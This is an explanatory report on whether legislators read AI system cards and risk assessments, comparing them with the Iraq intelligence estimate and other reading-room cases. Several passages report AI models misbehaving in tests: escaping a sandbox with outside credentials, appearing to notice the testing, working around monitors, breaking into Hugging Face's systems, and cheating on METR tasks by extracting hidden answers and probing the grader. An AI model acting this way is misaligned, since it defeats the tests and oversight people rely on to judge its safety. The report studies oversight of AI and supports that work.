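# Whether legislators read AI risk assessments, and whether required briefings change their decisions

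## How an AI risk assessment reaches a legislator

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test these models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and publish the results in long documents called system cards. Legislators vote on AI law, set the budgets of the agencies that oversee the industry, and question its executives. This report is about whether they read the test results before doing so, and whether they decide differently if someone explains the findings to them, perhaps because a rule requires it. Direct evidence on AI is thin, so much of the answer has to come from older cases in war powers, state legislatures, courts and environmental law.

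### What the tests and documents contain

A frontier evaluation checks a frontier model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. In the simplest kind, as Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, an evaluator gives the model harmful requests and records whether it refuses, offers a safe alternative, or helps. In red-teaming, people try to get round the model's safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questions. In other tests, the model gets tools and a task with many steps, because some dangers don't appear in the answer to a single question.

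Anthropic ran a test of that longer kind on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. It put the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with deliberately weakened restrictions and gave it more than 1,800 tasks, most of which it could solve only by getting out. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. This may be a large improvement, but the new model also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

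Governments also run evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a mock company network, then set OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to extract an encrypted copy of the administrator's password. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and one attempt took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian account of a report in the Guardian. The tested version had its cyber safeguards switched off, and the network had no real users and no security team monitoring it. AISI still thought the results were more likely to understate the danger than to overstate it. A legislator who hears only "12 out of 12" can't tell what the result implies for a hospital or a bank.

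Results like these end up in several types of document. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) groups system cards with model cards, preparedness reports and safety-framework documents. Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are standing policies in which developers define levels of danger. Anthropic also publishes redacted risk reports, which make a broader argument about catastrophic harm. The system card applies all this to one model. Outside testers, including AISI and the evaluation organisation METR, supply their own findings. Developers also publish a launch page, which most people will see first. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with software migrations and black holes, and has one section on safety and alignment.

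### One system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a good example of an AI risk assessment. The two are the same model, released to the general public as Fable, with stricter safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos. The document opens with a four-page summary, and its contents list runs to page 210. Tests tied to the Responsible Scaling Policy take up 31 of those pages, cyber 14, and alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends) 49. Another 27 pages cover the model's welfare, and 40 cover its abilities in coding, science, office work and other areas.

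Anthropic found that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It also found that the model had the strongest cyber abilities of any it had released, but was still much worse at AI research than the company's own researchers. The company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cyber evaluations had made it less certain.

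As that last finding shows, a card typically conveys uncertainty in words. Two careful readers could take "low" to mean quite different things, since it is not a probability. Anthropic holds its judgment on weapons "with some uncertainty". On a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with a danger threshold. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed to have reached its ceiling. The card also contains plenty of numbers. For example, Anthropic's monitors caught the model working around its controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they checked. But somebody at the company had to judge that this figure meant "low", because no formula converts one into the other.

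Even a proper statistical interval leaves open the question a legislator would most want settled, which is how sure a company should have to be before it says a model hasn't reached a threshold. In the successor card, for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated how much faster AI progress had become, and the threshold was a doubling. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the estimate as 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz answered that nobody can rule out a doubling when the interval includes 2 and 32 of 100 reruns of the calculation came out at 2 or more. By his account, the company announced a day later, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. He is one commentator with firm views,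 but the arithmetic is easy to check.

Knowing the layout of one system card doesn't make the next much quicker to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days after Anthropic's, and its chapter on the Preparedness Framework starts on page 71, while the corresponding chapter in Anthropic's card starts on page 14. Results are even harder to compare. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that the companies often test different things, and that even on a shared benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings.

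### Who decides what

The developer decides first whether to release a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", and released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

The executive branch can intervene in that choice. In June, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced a launch limited to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Two weeks earlier, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had stopped after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. That source is a software vendor's archive page and not the best authority. In early August, the government added a voluntary security review before release, though its terms remain unclear.

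Legislators can affect these decisions only indirectly, by passing and amending statutes, setting budgets, holding hearings, issuing subpoenas and writing letters. In December 2025 four US senators wrote to eight companies to ask for timelier disclosures. They called system cards and similar reports the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels" for AI models. *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), from Senator Britt's office, reproduces part of the letter.

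Companies usually publish a system card when they release the model. OpenAI dated its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) November 17, the day it announced the release, so the company had already made the release decision that the tests informed before a member of Congress could read the card. A legislator who reads it can influence only what comes afterwards, such as the rules for later models, the money for government testing, and the content of future cards. Anthropic's compliance framework, which governs part of its testing, already follows a California statute and the EU's code of practice.

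Such a decision is high-stakes when a mistake would do great harm and be hard to undo. With frontier AI, legislators could err by regulating too little or too hastily. The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu backs a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and he fears a world in which they can't. House Speaker Mike Johnson fears that hurried regulation would make the United States lose a technological race with China, which he calls a threat to every American. Leaving the law as it stands is also a choice with consequences. Even a small chance of a very large loss is enough to make the stakes high, so the difference between "low" and "very low" deserves a legislator's attention.

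### From the test to the member

The full path runs from test to report, summary, staff, briefing, member and finally decision. Anthropic's evaluators ran the influence-campaign test described earlier and wrote about two pages on it, which someone condensed into one sentence of the executive summary. A congressional aide who reads the summary must decide whether to include a result that the company itself calls inconclusive in a one-page memo for the member. If the aide leaves it out, the member will probably never know that the test took place. Otherwise, the member may raise it at a briefing, where a presenter answers from memory.

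Each person who passes on an assessment chooses what to include, and the first usually works for the company whose product is being tested. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations in its September card in-house. People who handle an assessment later can't restore what the developer left out. In-house testing doesn't prove bias, and Anthropic did publish the unflattering results.

Many findings reach legislators without going through every step. A member can see a press story before any aide has opened the card. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked in September for a classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing, and Johnson wanted Congress to meet with the top AI executives. Either meeting could take place without anyone there having read any of an assessment. Responsibility for AI is also spread over many committees, as The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI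 grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* notes, so no single office clearly has the duty to read the assessments.

At two minutes a page, which is comfortable for prose but too fast for dense tables, the 210 pages would take seven hours to read and the four-page summary would take eight minutes. Reading only the chapters on the scaling policy, cyber and alignment, which total 94 pages, would take a little over three hours.

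When Congress returned on September 14, two weeks after the card came out, the House had four legislative days left before its members went off to campaign. A member who read the card for an hour on each of those days would have reached page 120, well into the alignment chapter but seven pages short of the section on how far to trust it. The hour a day is an assumption, and members can also read on planes and at weekends. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had all released models in the same week as Anthropic, and Anthropic replaced this model after ten weeks. A member could find seven hours to read for an important decision, but that is a lot to ask for a single document that will soon be out of date, which helps to explain why the summary, the aide and the briefing matter so much.

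### Steps of engagement and steps of outcome

The1 statement "The senator has seen the report" is ambiguous. Separating engagement, which is what a decision-maker does with a report, from outcome, which is what a report or briefing might change, helps clarify it. Both have ascending levels, and each level needs its own evidence.

| | Step | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Receives | The report reaches the office | A delivery record |
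| | Opens | Someone looks inside | A sign-in sheet or download log |
| | Reads | The member goes through the text | Mostly the member's own word |
| | Understands | The member grasps findings and limits | Answers to questions about them |
| | Uses | A finding enters the member's reasoning | A question, speech or amendment that draws on it |
| Outcome | Belief | The member's view of the risk shifts | A survey before and after |
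| | Public position | The member takes a stand | A statement, letter or cosponsorship |
| | Vote | The member votes differently | A roll call |
| | Text of the law | The wording changes | A comparison of drafts |
| | Effect in the world | Developers or agencies act differently | Data over years |

Cosponsorship, a legislator's formal signature in support of a bill before any vote, will come up often because researchers can count it. Signing takes legislators little effort and commits them to little.

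Progress on one step doesn't necessarily lead to progress on the next. An office can receive a system card that nobody opens, and a member can read all 210 pages and come away thinking that "low" means "negligible". Steps can also be skipped. A senator who asks a witness a question written by an aide can use a finding without having read any of the assessment. Similarly, the 2025 letter from four senators is good evidence of their public position on system cards, but not that any of them had read one.

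One outcome also doesn't guarantee the next. Johnson and his fellow Republican Anna Paulina Luna heard the same warnings in September, but she called for a special session on AI and he argued against emergency action. A member may take a position and never get to vote on it, as could happen to supporters of the AI bills then before the House, none of which looked close to passing. A changed vote doesn't affect the law if the bill would have passed or failed anyway. Once passed, a law still needs an agency with the staff and the will to enforce it. A claim that a briefing "worked" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which step the briefing affected.

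### What a field experiment adds

A field experiment randomly assigns people in their normal work to receive something or not, then compares what they do. Suppose researchers draw 100 names at random from 200 legislators, invite those members to a briefing on AI risk, and count cosponsors of a safety bill a month later. Among the invited, the number rises from 20 to 35. Other events that month may explain part of the rise. In one week of September 2026, for example, a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning and the company's chief executive called for a slower pace of development, which might have moved any legislator to cosponsor. The 100 uninvited members heard the same news. If their number rose from 20 to 32, the invitation accounts for only about three of the 15 new cosponsors, and with groups of this size chance alone could easily produce a gap of three. Random assignment also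 matters because members who choose to attend a briefing on AI risk tend to be those who already worry about it. For the same reason, the researchers have to compare everyone they invited, including those who didn't attend, with everyone they didn't invite. Even then, if invited members pass on what they learned to the others, the two groups will grow more alike and the experiment will understate the briefing's effect.

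## How many legislators read the full report

The best-documented case of whether legislators read a risk assessment dates from October 2002, when Congress was about to vote on whether President George W. Bush could use force against Iraq. The US intelligence agencies had just finished a 92-page National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An NIE is the agencies' joint written judgment on a security question. Members of Congress, and aides with the right security clearance, could read it in a secure room in the Capitol. Everyone else could read only a public version. The Senate Intelligence Committee later criticised that version for its changes to the classified text, as the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported.

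An NIE resembles a system card in that specialists write it, put much of their uncertainty into words, and don't always agree. In this one the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if nobody stopped it, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Technical experts at the Department of Energy dissented on one piece of evidence, a set of aluminium tubes, which they thought were more likely for rocket launchers than for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence experts saw no "compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear programme. Jackson's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq* describes these dissents and notes that the agencies' main judgment was wrong.

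At two minutes a page, the NIE takes about three hours to read, roughly as long as the chapters on the scaling policy, cyber and alignment in Anthropic's September system card. The NIE came out ten days before the vote, so lack of time can't fully explain how few senators read it.

### Six senators or 22

No more than six senators and a handful of House members read past the five-page executive summary, according to a 2004 Washington Post report that Jackson quotes. The newspaper's sources were congressional aides who guarded the document.

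In 2007 The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress, got a much higher number by asking the senators. Its reporters contacted all 69 sitting senators who had taken part in the vote, as well as former senators. According to The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 said they had read the document. The offices of 38 said the senator had not read all of it or could not recall. Six senators declined to comment and 30 didn't reply. So 22 of the 60 who answered said they had read the NIE, but the share was probably lower among those who didn't answer, because senators who had read it had a good reason to reply.

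Embarrassment may explain part of the gap between six and 22. By 2007 it looked bad to have voted for the war without reading the evidence, and Jackson suspects that some senators claimed to have read more than they had. John Edwards, who was running for president, told a campaign audience that he had read the document and later took it back. Senators ran little risk by exaggerating because people disagreed about whether a list of readers existed. The Hill believed the Post had relied on logs that senators had to sign, but a spokeswoman for Jay Rockefeller, who by then chaired the Intelligence Committee, said there was no record.

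The two counts also measured different things. If the aides were counting visitors to the secure room, they would have missed Russ Feingold, who saw a draft at a closed hearing weeks before the vote. They might also have missed members of the Intelligence Committee who read the text during committee work. That could matter a good deal, because all but one of the committee's Democrats recalled reading the NIE, and few senators outside the committee did. People also disagree about how much of a document someone has to finish to have "read" it. Ben Nelson of Nebraska said he had read the parts he thought most important, and doubted that anybody had read the whole thing.

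A former senior intelligence staffer told The Hill that the exact number was hard to establish but certainly below ten. That fits the Post's figure, although both come from unnamed congressional aides and may trace back to the same people. The number who read the NIE from start to finish is probably closer to six than to 22. Even on the higher count, most senators very likely voted on the war without reading it in full.

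Many of the others had relied on staff memos and on top-secret briefings from the secretaries of state and defence and the director of the CIA, all of whom served an administration that wanted the resolution to pass. Asked whether she regretted not reading the NIE, Hillary Clinton said that she knew all the arguments from briefings and had sought out dissenting opinions (NPR, 2007).

### How the readers voted

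The Senate passed the resolution by 77 votes to 23. Fifteen senators whose votes are known said publicly how much of the NIE they had read.

| What the senator read | Voted for the resolution | Voted against |
|---|---|---|
| The NIE | Joe Biden (D), Jay Rockefeller (D), Pat Roberts (R) | Bob Graham (D), Patrick Leahy (D) |
| Parts, a summary or a draft | Ben Nelson (D), John Kerry (D) | Russ Feingold (D) |
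| Not the full report | Hillary Clinton (D), John Edwards (D), Chris Dodd (D), John McCain (R), Sam Brownback (R), Bob Smith (R), James Inhofe (R) | None |

Two of the five readers voted no, compared with one of the other ten. This sample of 15 is too small and selective to show that reading made senators more sceptical, although Graham and Leahy both said that it did. Journalists quoted these people because they made good examples, and several of the non-readers are included only because they later ran for president.

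Party accounts for much of the difference. Only one Republican senator voted against the resolution, while Democrats split 29 to 21 in favor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some in Congress Rethinking War Vote Based on False Data*. So about 42% of all Democratic senators voted no. Of the four Democrats in the table who read the NIE, two voted no, about what one would expect if reading it made no difference.

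The bigger problem is that senators chose whether to read. PolitiFact recounts that Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee in 2002, demanded that the CIA director produce the NIE after learning that the White House hadn't asked for one. He probably had doubts already. Reading may have strengthened them, or it may have given him better arguments for a vote he would have cast anyway. He said that reading it moved him, which deserves some weight, but he said so after the war had gone badly. Comparing readers with non-readers therefore can't establish whether reading changed votes, and comparing legislators who attend a briefing with those who stay away has the same problem.

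Careful readers could also draw opposite conclusions from the report. Leahy said its findings were enough to make him vote against the war, while Roberts said it had convinced him that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Jackson doubts that wider reading would have created many more sceptics, because even the State Department's dissenters saw signs of at least a limited nuclear effort.

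Senators' later statements give some evidence of whether better information would have changed their votes. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the agencies had exaggerated the threat, and reporters asked senators whether they would have voted differently had they known. Rockefeller and Dianne Feinstein said they would have, and John Breaux said he likely would have. McCain thought he would probably have voted the same way, and Richard Lugar was sure he would have, the Los Angeles Times reported. Opponents would have needed another 28 votes to defeat the resolution. Rockefeller had read the NIE and still voted for the resolution. Reading an assessment can't protect a legislator from its errors unless it records its authors' disagreements and the legislator takes them seriously.

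How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. A system card is much easier to get than the NIE was, because an aide can open it at a desk without a clearance. But senators in 2002 knew that the NIE bore on a specific vote about war, and they knew when that vote would take place. A system card usually isn't tied to a vote, so a legislator has less reason to read it promptly.

### Other reading rooms

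Similarly, few members of Congress asked to read the draft of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement that the Obama administration was negotiating with 11 other countries, although many had complained loudly about its secrecy. In 2015 Congress was debating a "fast track" bill that would limit it to a yes-or-no vote on the finished deal. About 40 House members (9%) and three senators (3%) had asked to see the text in the three years since the White House made it available, according to records described in The Hill's *Lawmakers pass up chance to read ‘secret’ trade text*.

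The reading conditions put people off. Senators had to hand over their phones and read the trade agreement in a soundproof basement room while an official from the US Trade Representative's office watched. They had to leave any notes behind, could bring only aides with high-level clearances, and couldn't ask outside lawyers to analyse the wording, KPBS (2015) reported. Without expert help, a legislator could read every word of a trade agreement and still not know what it would do to a particular industry.

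Members also gave reasons unrelated to the room. Pat Tiberi, a Republican who chaired the House trade subcommittee, said the text was still unfinished and that talking to the negotiators mattered as much as reading it. Charles Rangel, a Democrat, said the administration had already told members what the deal left out, including the job-creation measures he wanted. Ron Kind, another Democrat, believed more than 40 members had seen the text by then, and said he had helped organise dozens of sessions in which Democrats went through parts of it. Those sessions would count as engagement with the text, but they might not appear in a record of requests to view it.

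A few weeks later, a reporter asked the House and Senate security offices which members had visited the room and whether the offices kept a log. Neither would answer, according to The Intercept (2015). Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, guessed that the number of members who had read the agreement was in single digits. He had no inside knowledge, as the Trade Representative's office had refused his request to see it. His guess may be right if "read" means the whole text, but it is well below the 43 requests in The Hill's records. By then, 219 representatives and 62 senators had voted for fast track. Most of them had probably never seen the text, though interest may have grown after The Hill's count.

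The British Parliament had a similar case over Brexit. After the Commons voted to make the government release its studies of how Brexit would affect the economy, the government put 850 pages on 58 sectors in a reading room for members of both Houses. Andrea Leadsom, the minister who managed government business in the Commons, soon complained that only 16 members had looked at them, according to The New World's *Only 16 MPs and peers have read Brexit analysis documents, claims Leadsom*. That was around 1% of the 650 MPs and several hundred peers entitled to go.

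Leadsom had a political reason to cite a low number, since she was accusing the opposition of making a fuss over papers it didn't bother to read. She also spoke early. A Commons committee published the analyses on 21 December 2017 (UK Parliament, 2017), so nobody needed to visit the room after that, and any later count of visitors would miss people who read the papers at home.

Some members may have stayed away because they had heard the papers weren't worth the trip. Dick Newby, who led the Liberal Democrats in the Lords, said they described the current situation and didn't assess the impact. A senior Labour source said the government had edited them so heavily that they added little to what was already public, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs hit out at ‘ridiculous’ security around Brexit impact reports*. Skipping a document is reasonable if a trusted colleague has read it and found nothing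 in it. A low reading count is worrying only when the document contains something legislators need and can't easily get elsewhere.

### Reports that anyone can download

System cards are public, so online reports may be a closer comparison than documents kept in a guarded room. Doemeland and Trevino (2014), in *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, matched the web addresses of 1,611 of the Bank's policy reports from fiscal years 2008 to 2012 with download counts. Almost a third of the reports (517) had no downloads, and about 40% had between one and 100. Only 25 had more than 1,000, and the most popular, on Vietnam, had 2,955.

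Downloads also fell quickly, from an average of 1.6 a day per report in the first year to 0.6 in the second and about 0.4 in the third. People have even less time to read a system card before a new model replaces the one it describes.

These numbers attracted attention when they came out, but they are easy to overinterpret. The Bank wrote many of the reports to answer narrow technical questions or to help design a loan, and only about half were explicitly meant to inform public debate. The data didn't show who downloaded the reports, so a download by a finance minister counts the same as one by a student. A government that commissioned a report might also have received it directly. The Bank asked users of its reports and advice about 210 projects. For 113 of these, it got an answer on whether the work had led to a change in policy, regulations or institutions, and for 77% of those 113 the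 answer was yes. That share is surely too high, because the Bank's team leaders could choose whom to ask, but it suggests that a report can influence a government without anyone downloading it from the public website.

The World Bank responded that its knowledge products had been downloaded more than 3.4 million times in total over two years. Both claims can be true, since a small number of titles attract most of the readers. Doemeland and Trevino found that reports tended to be read more if they were expensive to produce, covered several sectors, or dealt with a populous middle-income country. By analogy, the card for a famous new AI model probably has far more readers than the card for a minor update. Readership figures for either card would not show how many of the readers are legislators.

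In 2025 the United Nations reviewed its own reports and found that the top 5% had more than 5,500 downloads each, while one in five had fewer than 1,000, according to Reuters' *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read*. Secretary-General António Guterres presented this as a weakness. But a UN report with 900 downloads, in that bottom fifth, would have come close to the World Bank's top 25. Whether a report counts as widely read depends heavily on its intended audience. If a report is meant for the 535 voting members of the US Congress, a few hundred downloads would be excellent if they came from members, while 10,000 downloads by other people would be of no direct use.

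Congress also orders far more reports than its members could read. The executive branch and the courts send it thousands every year (Library of Congress, 2024). Congress requests them to monitor agencies' work, check that they comply with the law, and inform its own decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports*.

It is hard to say how many reports go unread, because the House has trouble establishing that some of them are even due. A House rule tells the Clerk, the chamber's chief record-keeper, to give every member a list of the reports that agencies must submit. But the Clerk has read the rule as covering only reports to Congress as a whole, and has left out those that go to committees and subcommittees. Schuman (2024), in testimony to the House, attributed this to a shortage of resources. Nobody will notice that a report is missing if it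 was never listed as due. Records are therefore patchy even on whether legislators receive reports, the lowest step of engagement, and good data on the higher steps is unlikely.

An unread report may still do some good, because an agency has to collect the facts to write it and a committee can go back to it when something goes wrong. But these benefits don't help a legislator who is about to vote.

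### The ban on state AI laws

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for the bill and later admitted she hadn't known about the ban. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Greene's admission is more believable than the senators' 2007 claims because it made her look careless. It concerns a bill rather than a risk assessment, which arguably makes it more troubling, since members vote on bills but are not required to open a system card. If a member can overlook a provision that would block every state from regulating a major technology for a decade, she can certainly overlook an inconclusive test result on page 60 of a company's report.

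Still, this is one member's account of one provision. It doesn't show how many of her colleagues also missed the ban, or how many knew about it and voted for the bill because of its other provisions. The Senate's vote isn't evidence that senators read the bill more closely, either. By then the ban had become a public controversy, and a senator could have learned about it from the news, a colleague or a state official. A striking provision can become common knowledge in Congress even if very few members find it themselves. The same could happen to a finding in a system card, but only if somebody reads the card closely enough to find it and then publicizes it enough.

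### What letters reveal

System cards and the International AI Safety Report, a public review of the evidence by a large group of experts, aren't kept in a secure room where a guard can count visitors. A company could count downloads of its system card, but like the World Bank, it would have difficulty telling legislators from everyone else. So the most useful evidence of reading is often in what legislators write afterwards. The more a letter depends on details found only in the document, the stronger the evidence that somebody in the office opened it.

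By this standard, the four senators' letters of December 2025 are weak evidence that anyone in their offices read a card. In the passages that Senator Katie Britt's office published, the senators cite no result from any particular card. Their examples of harm are reports of chatbots encouraging suicidal thoughts and other dangerous behaviour in children. Even a complaint that a card was late or missing would not require anyone to have read one, since an office can check that on the company's website.

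In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In mid-September, ten House members from both parties wrote to the chamber's leaders, asking them to take up AI legislation immediately. They pointed out that, by OpenAI's own account, the company took about a week to realise what had happened, and they concluded that Congress can't rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes the letter.

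That detail comes from a company disclosure, and the members used it to support an argument, so the letter counts as "uses", the top step of engagement. But the press had covered the breach heavily, and an aide could have taken the fact from a news story without opening OpenAI's report. Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, led the letter, and the other nine signatories may have read only his draft. Several of the signatories already specialised in AI policy, so they are a poor guide to how the other 425 House members behave.

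Senator Josh Hawley's letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is probably the best evidence of the three. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. On September 9 he wrote that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the breach and had been "reckless" to continue testing after it detected rogue behaviour. He asked the company 16 detailed questions and demanded records by October 1, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

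Hawley's letter is good evidence that his office engaged with what OpenAI had published, but much weaker evidence that he did so himself. To complain about the redactions, someone had to notice them in the document or hear about them from someone who had. The sixteen questions also suggest that a person who knew the incident well worked out what was missing. That person may well have been an aide, since subcommittees have staff for this kind of work and a senator can sign a well-informed letter after a ten-minute conversation.

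Counting letters can also miss legislators who do read. A member who reads a system card, finds nothing alarming and moves on would not be counted, and neither would one who reads it and quietly votes differently a year later. The count would include legislators who were worried or angry enough to write, and those who had staff to help them.

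## What is lost between the full report and its summary

How much it matters that a legislator reads only a summary depends on what the summary leaves out. The Iraq NIE is a good test case because it exists in three versions: the full classified estimate, a classified summary at the front called the key judgments, and the public paper that the CIA published in October 2002. The White House released the key judgments in July 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, so anyone can now compare them with the public paper.

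### The Iraq estimate, line by line

The passage on chemical weapons is a clear example. In the classified key judgments, the agencies admitted to having "little specific information" on Iraq's stockpile, then estimated that Saddam Hussein probably had at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents and possibly as much as 500. The summary of the CIA's public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), changed this to "a few hundred metric tons" and left out the admission. The body of the paper gives the range of 100 to 500, but also without the admission.

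Other passages changed too. The classified wording in this table comes from the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, an appendix that reprints the key judgments as the White House released them.

| Subject | Classified key judgments | Public key judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Production of chemical agents | "We assess" that it has restarted | It has restarted |
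| Aluminium tubes | The Energy and State Departments dissent by name | "Some believe" the tubes are for conventional weapons |
| Drones | The Air Force's intelligence director disagrees that they are mainly for chemical or biological attack | "Most analysts believe" they are probably for biological attack |
| First nuclear weapon without foreign material | 2007 to 2009, with moderate confidence in that date | Last half of the decade, with no confidence level |
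| Attack on US soil | Probable if Saddam feared for his regime's survival, with low confidence | Iraq could deliver biological agents "potentially against the US Homeland" |

The last row probably mattered most for a vote on war. The agencies thought Saddam was holding off on terrorist attacks against the United States to avoid giving Washington a stronger reason to invade. They expected him to attempt them if he believed an invasion was about to topple him. A senator could reasonably have concluded that going to war would increase the danger to Americans at home. Readers of the public summary learned that Iraq might be able to strike the United States, but not when the agencies thought it would try.

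The Senate Intelligence Committee set out many of these differences in its 2004 report and asked officials to explain them. Officials replied that "we judge" and "we assess" no longer fitted because the public paper was meant to represent the whole government. They had removed the phrases "purely for stylistic reasons", the Los Angeles Times reported. That is believable, but an editor who dislikes "we" can write "the agencies assess", which still tells the reader that the claim is a judgment. Style also doesn't explain why someone added the words about the US homeland. According to a committee aide, neither the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, nor the official who oversaw the NIE knew who had added them.

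The public paper was only partly drawn from the NIE. The agencies had started drafting it in May 2002 at the request of the National Security Council, months before senators asked for an estimate, and officials later hurriedly merged that draft with declassified parts of the NIE. After a year of investigation, the committee's staff still couldn't say how the main differences between the two documents had come about.

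Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the changes "broke all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario". That is fair for most of the caveats and dissents, since the public version was more certain than the classified one about what the agencies knew and vaguer about who disagreed. But the public key judgments also left out two alarming items from the classified ones, an even chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme and a report that Iraqi buyers had sought mapping software that could help target the United States. Perhaps the agencies wanted to protect their sources.

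### What the classified summary kept

A senator who read only the classified summary was much better informed than one who read only the public paper. In a few pages, the agencies named the three dissenting bodies and rated their own confidence in the main findings as high, moderate or low. Secrecy explains some of the difference between the two summaries, but it didn't require anyone to drop the sentence about having little information. The Australian Parliament's reprint is good evidence that a short text can convey disagreement and doubt.

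Even so, much of the distortion was already in the classified summary before anyone wrote the public paper. Both versions state flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", but the Senate committee found that the agencies didn't have enough information to be certain of it. According to Kerr's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (2004), the committee concluded that the agencies had exaggerated the threat and failed to explain their uncertainty properly to policymakers.

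John McLaughlin, then acting director of central intelligence, agreed with critics that the key judgments lacked adequate qualification, but argued that anyone who read the NIE from cover to cover would find "ample material for serious debate". He was defending his own agency, but the text supports him on at least one point. On page 24, the agencies wrote that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore". On page 84, in an annex about aluminium tubes, the State Department's experts called claims that Iraq was buying uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Neither statement is in the key judgments, so only someone who read the annex would have seen the rebuttal.

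But a senator who stopped reading at page 30 would have seen the claim about uranium without the reply to it, and would have been better off with the summary on that subject. Someone who reads only part of a long report sees whatever happens to come first, rather than points selected for a summary.

Outsiders couldn't test McLaughlin's argument at the time. The National Security Archive, a research group that seeks the release of government documents, asked the CIA for the NIE and in June 2004 received a copy with text on only 14 of its 93 pages (National Security Archive, 2004). An AI company's system card is easier to check because the summary and the full text are usually in the same public file, though someone still has to read both.

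### One evaluation, five summaries

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single accurate line can distort an AI assessment. METR, an evaluation organisation, published it in June 2026, when the model was OpenAI's new flagship (METR, 2026). METR had set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task it can complete half the time. Length here means how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

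The model cheated on some tasks by exploiting bugs in the test environment instead of solving them as instructed. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another it hid code in its early submissions to find out how METR would test the final one. It cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, which differ in how they treat attempts where the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of 40-hour weeks. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably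 measure. METR considers none of the three results robust.

An aide with room for one line in a memo could choose any of these:

| One-line summary | What a legislator might conclude | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "It can do 11-hour tasks." | It is no better than models already on the market. | The figure depends on counting every cheating attempt as a failure. |
| "It can do 71-hour tasks." | It can do nearly two weeks of a professional's work. | The interval is too wide for the figure to mean much. |
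| "It can do 270-hour tasks." | It can do nearly seven weeks of work, and Congress should act now. | METR had to count cheating as success to get this. |
| "It cheats more than any other public model METR has tested." | It is out of control. | Prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. |
| "METR doesn't think it can fully automate AI research." | There is nothing to worry about. | METR relied partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied. |

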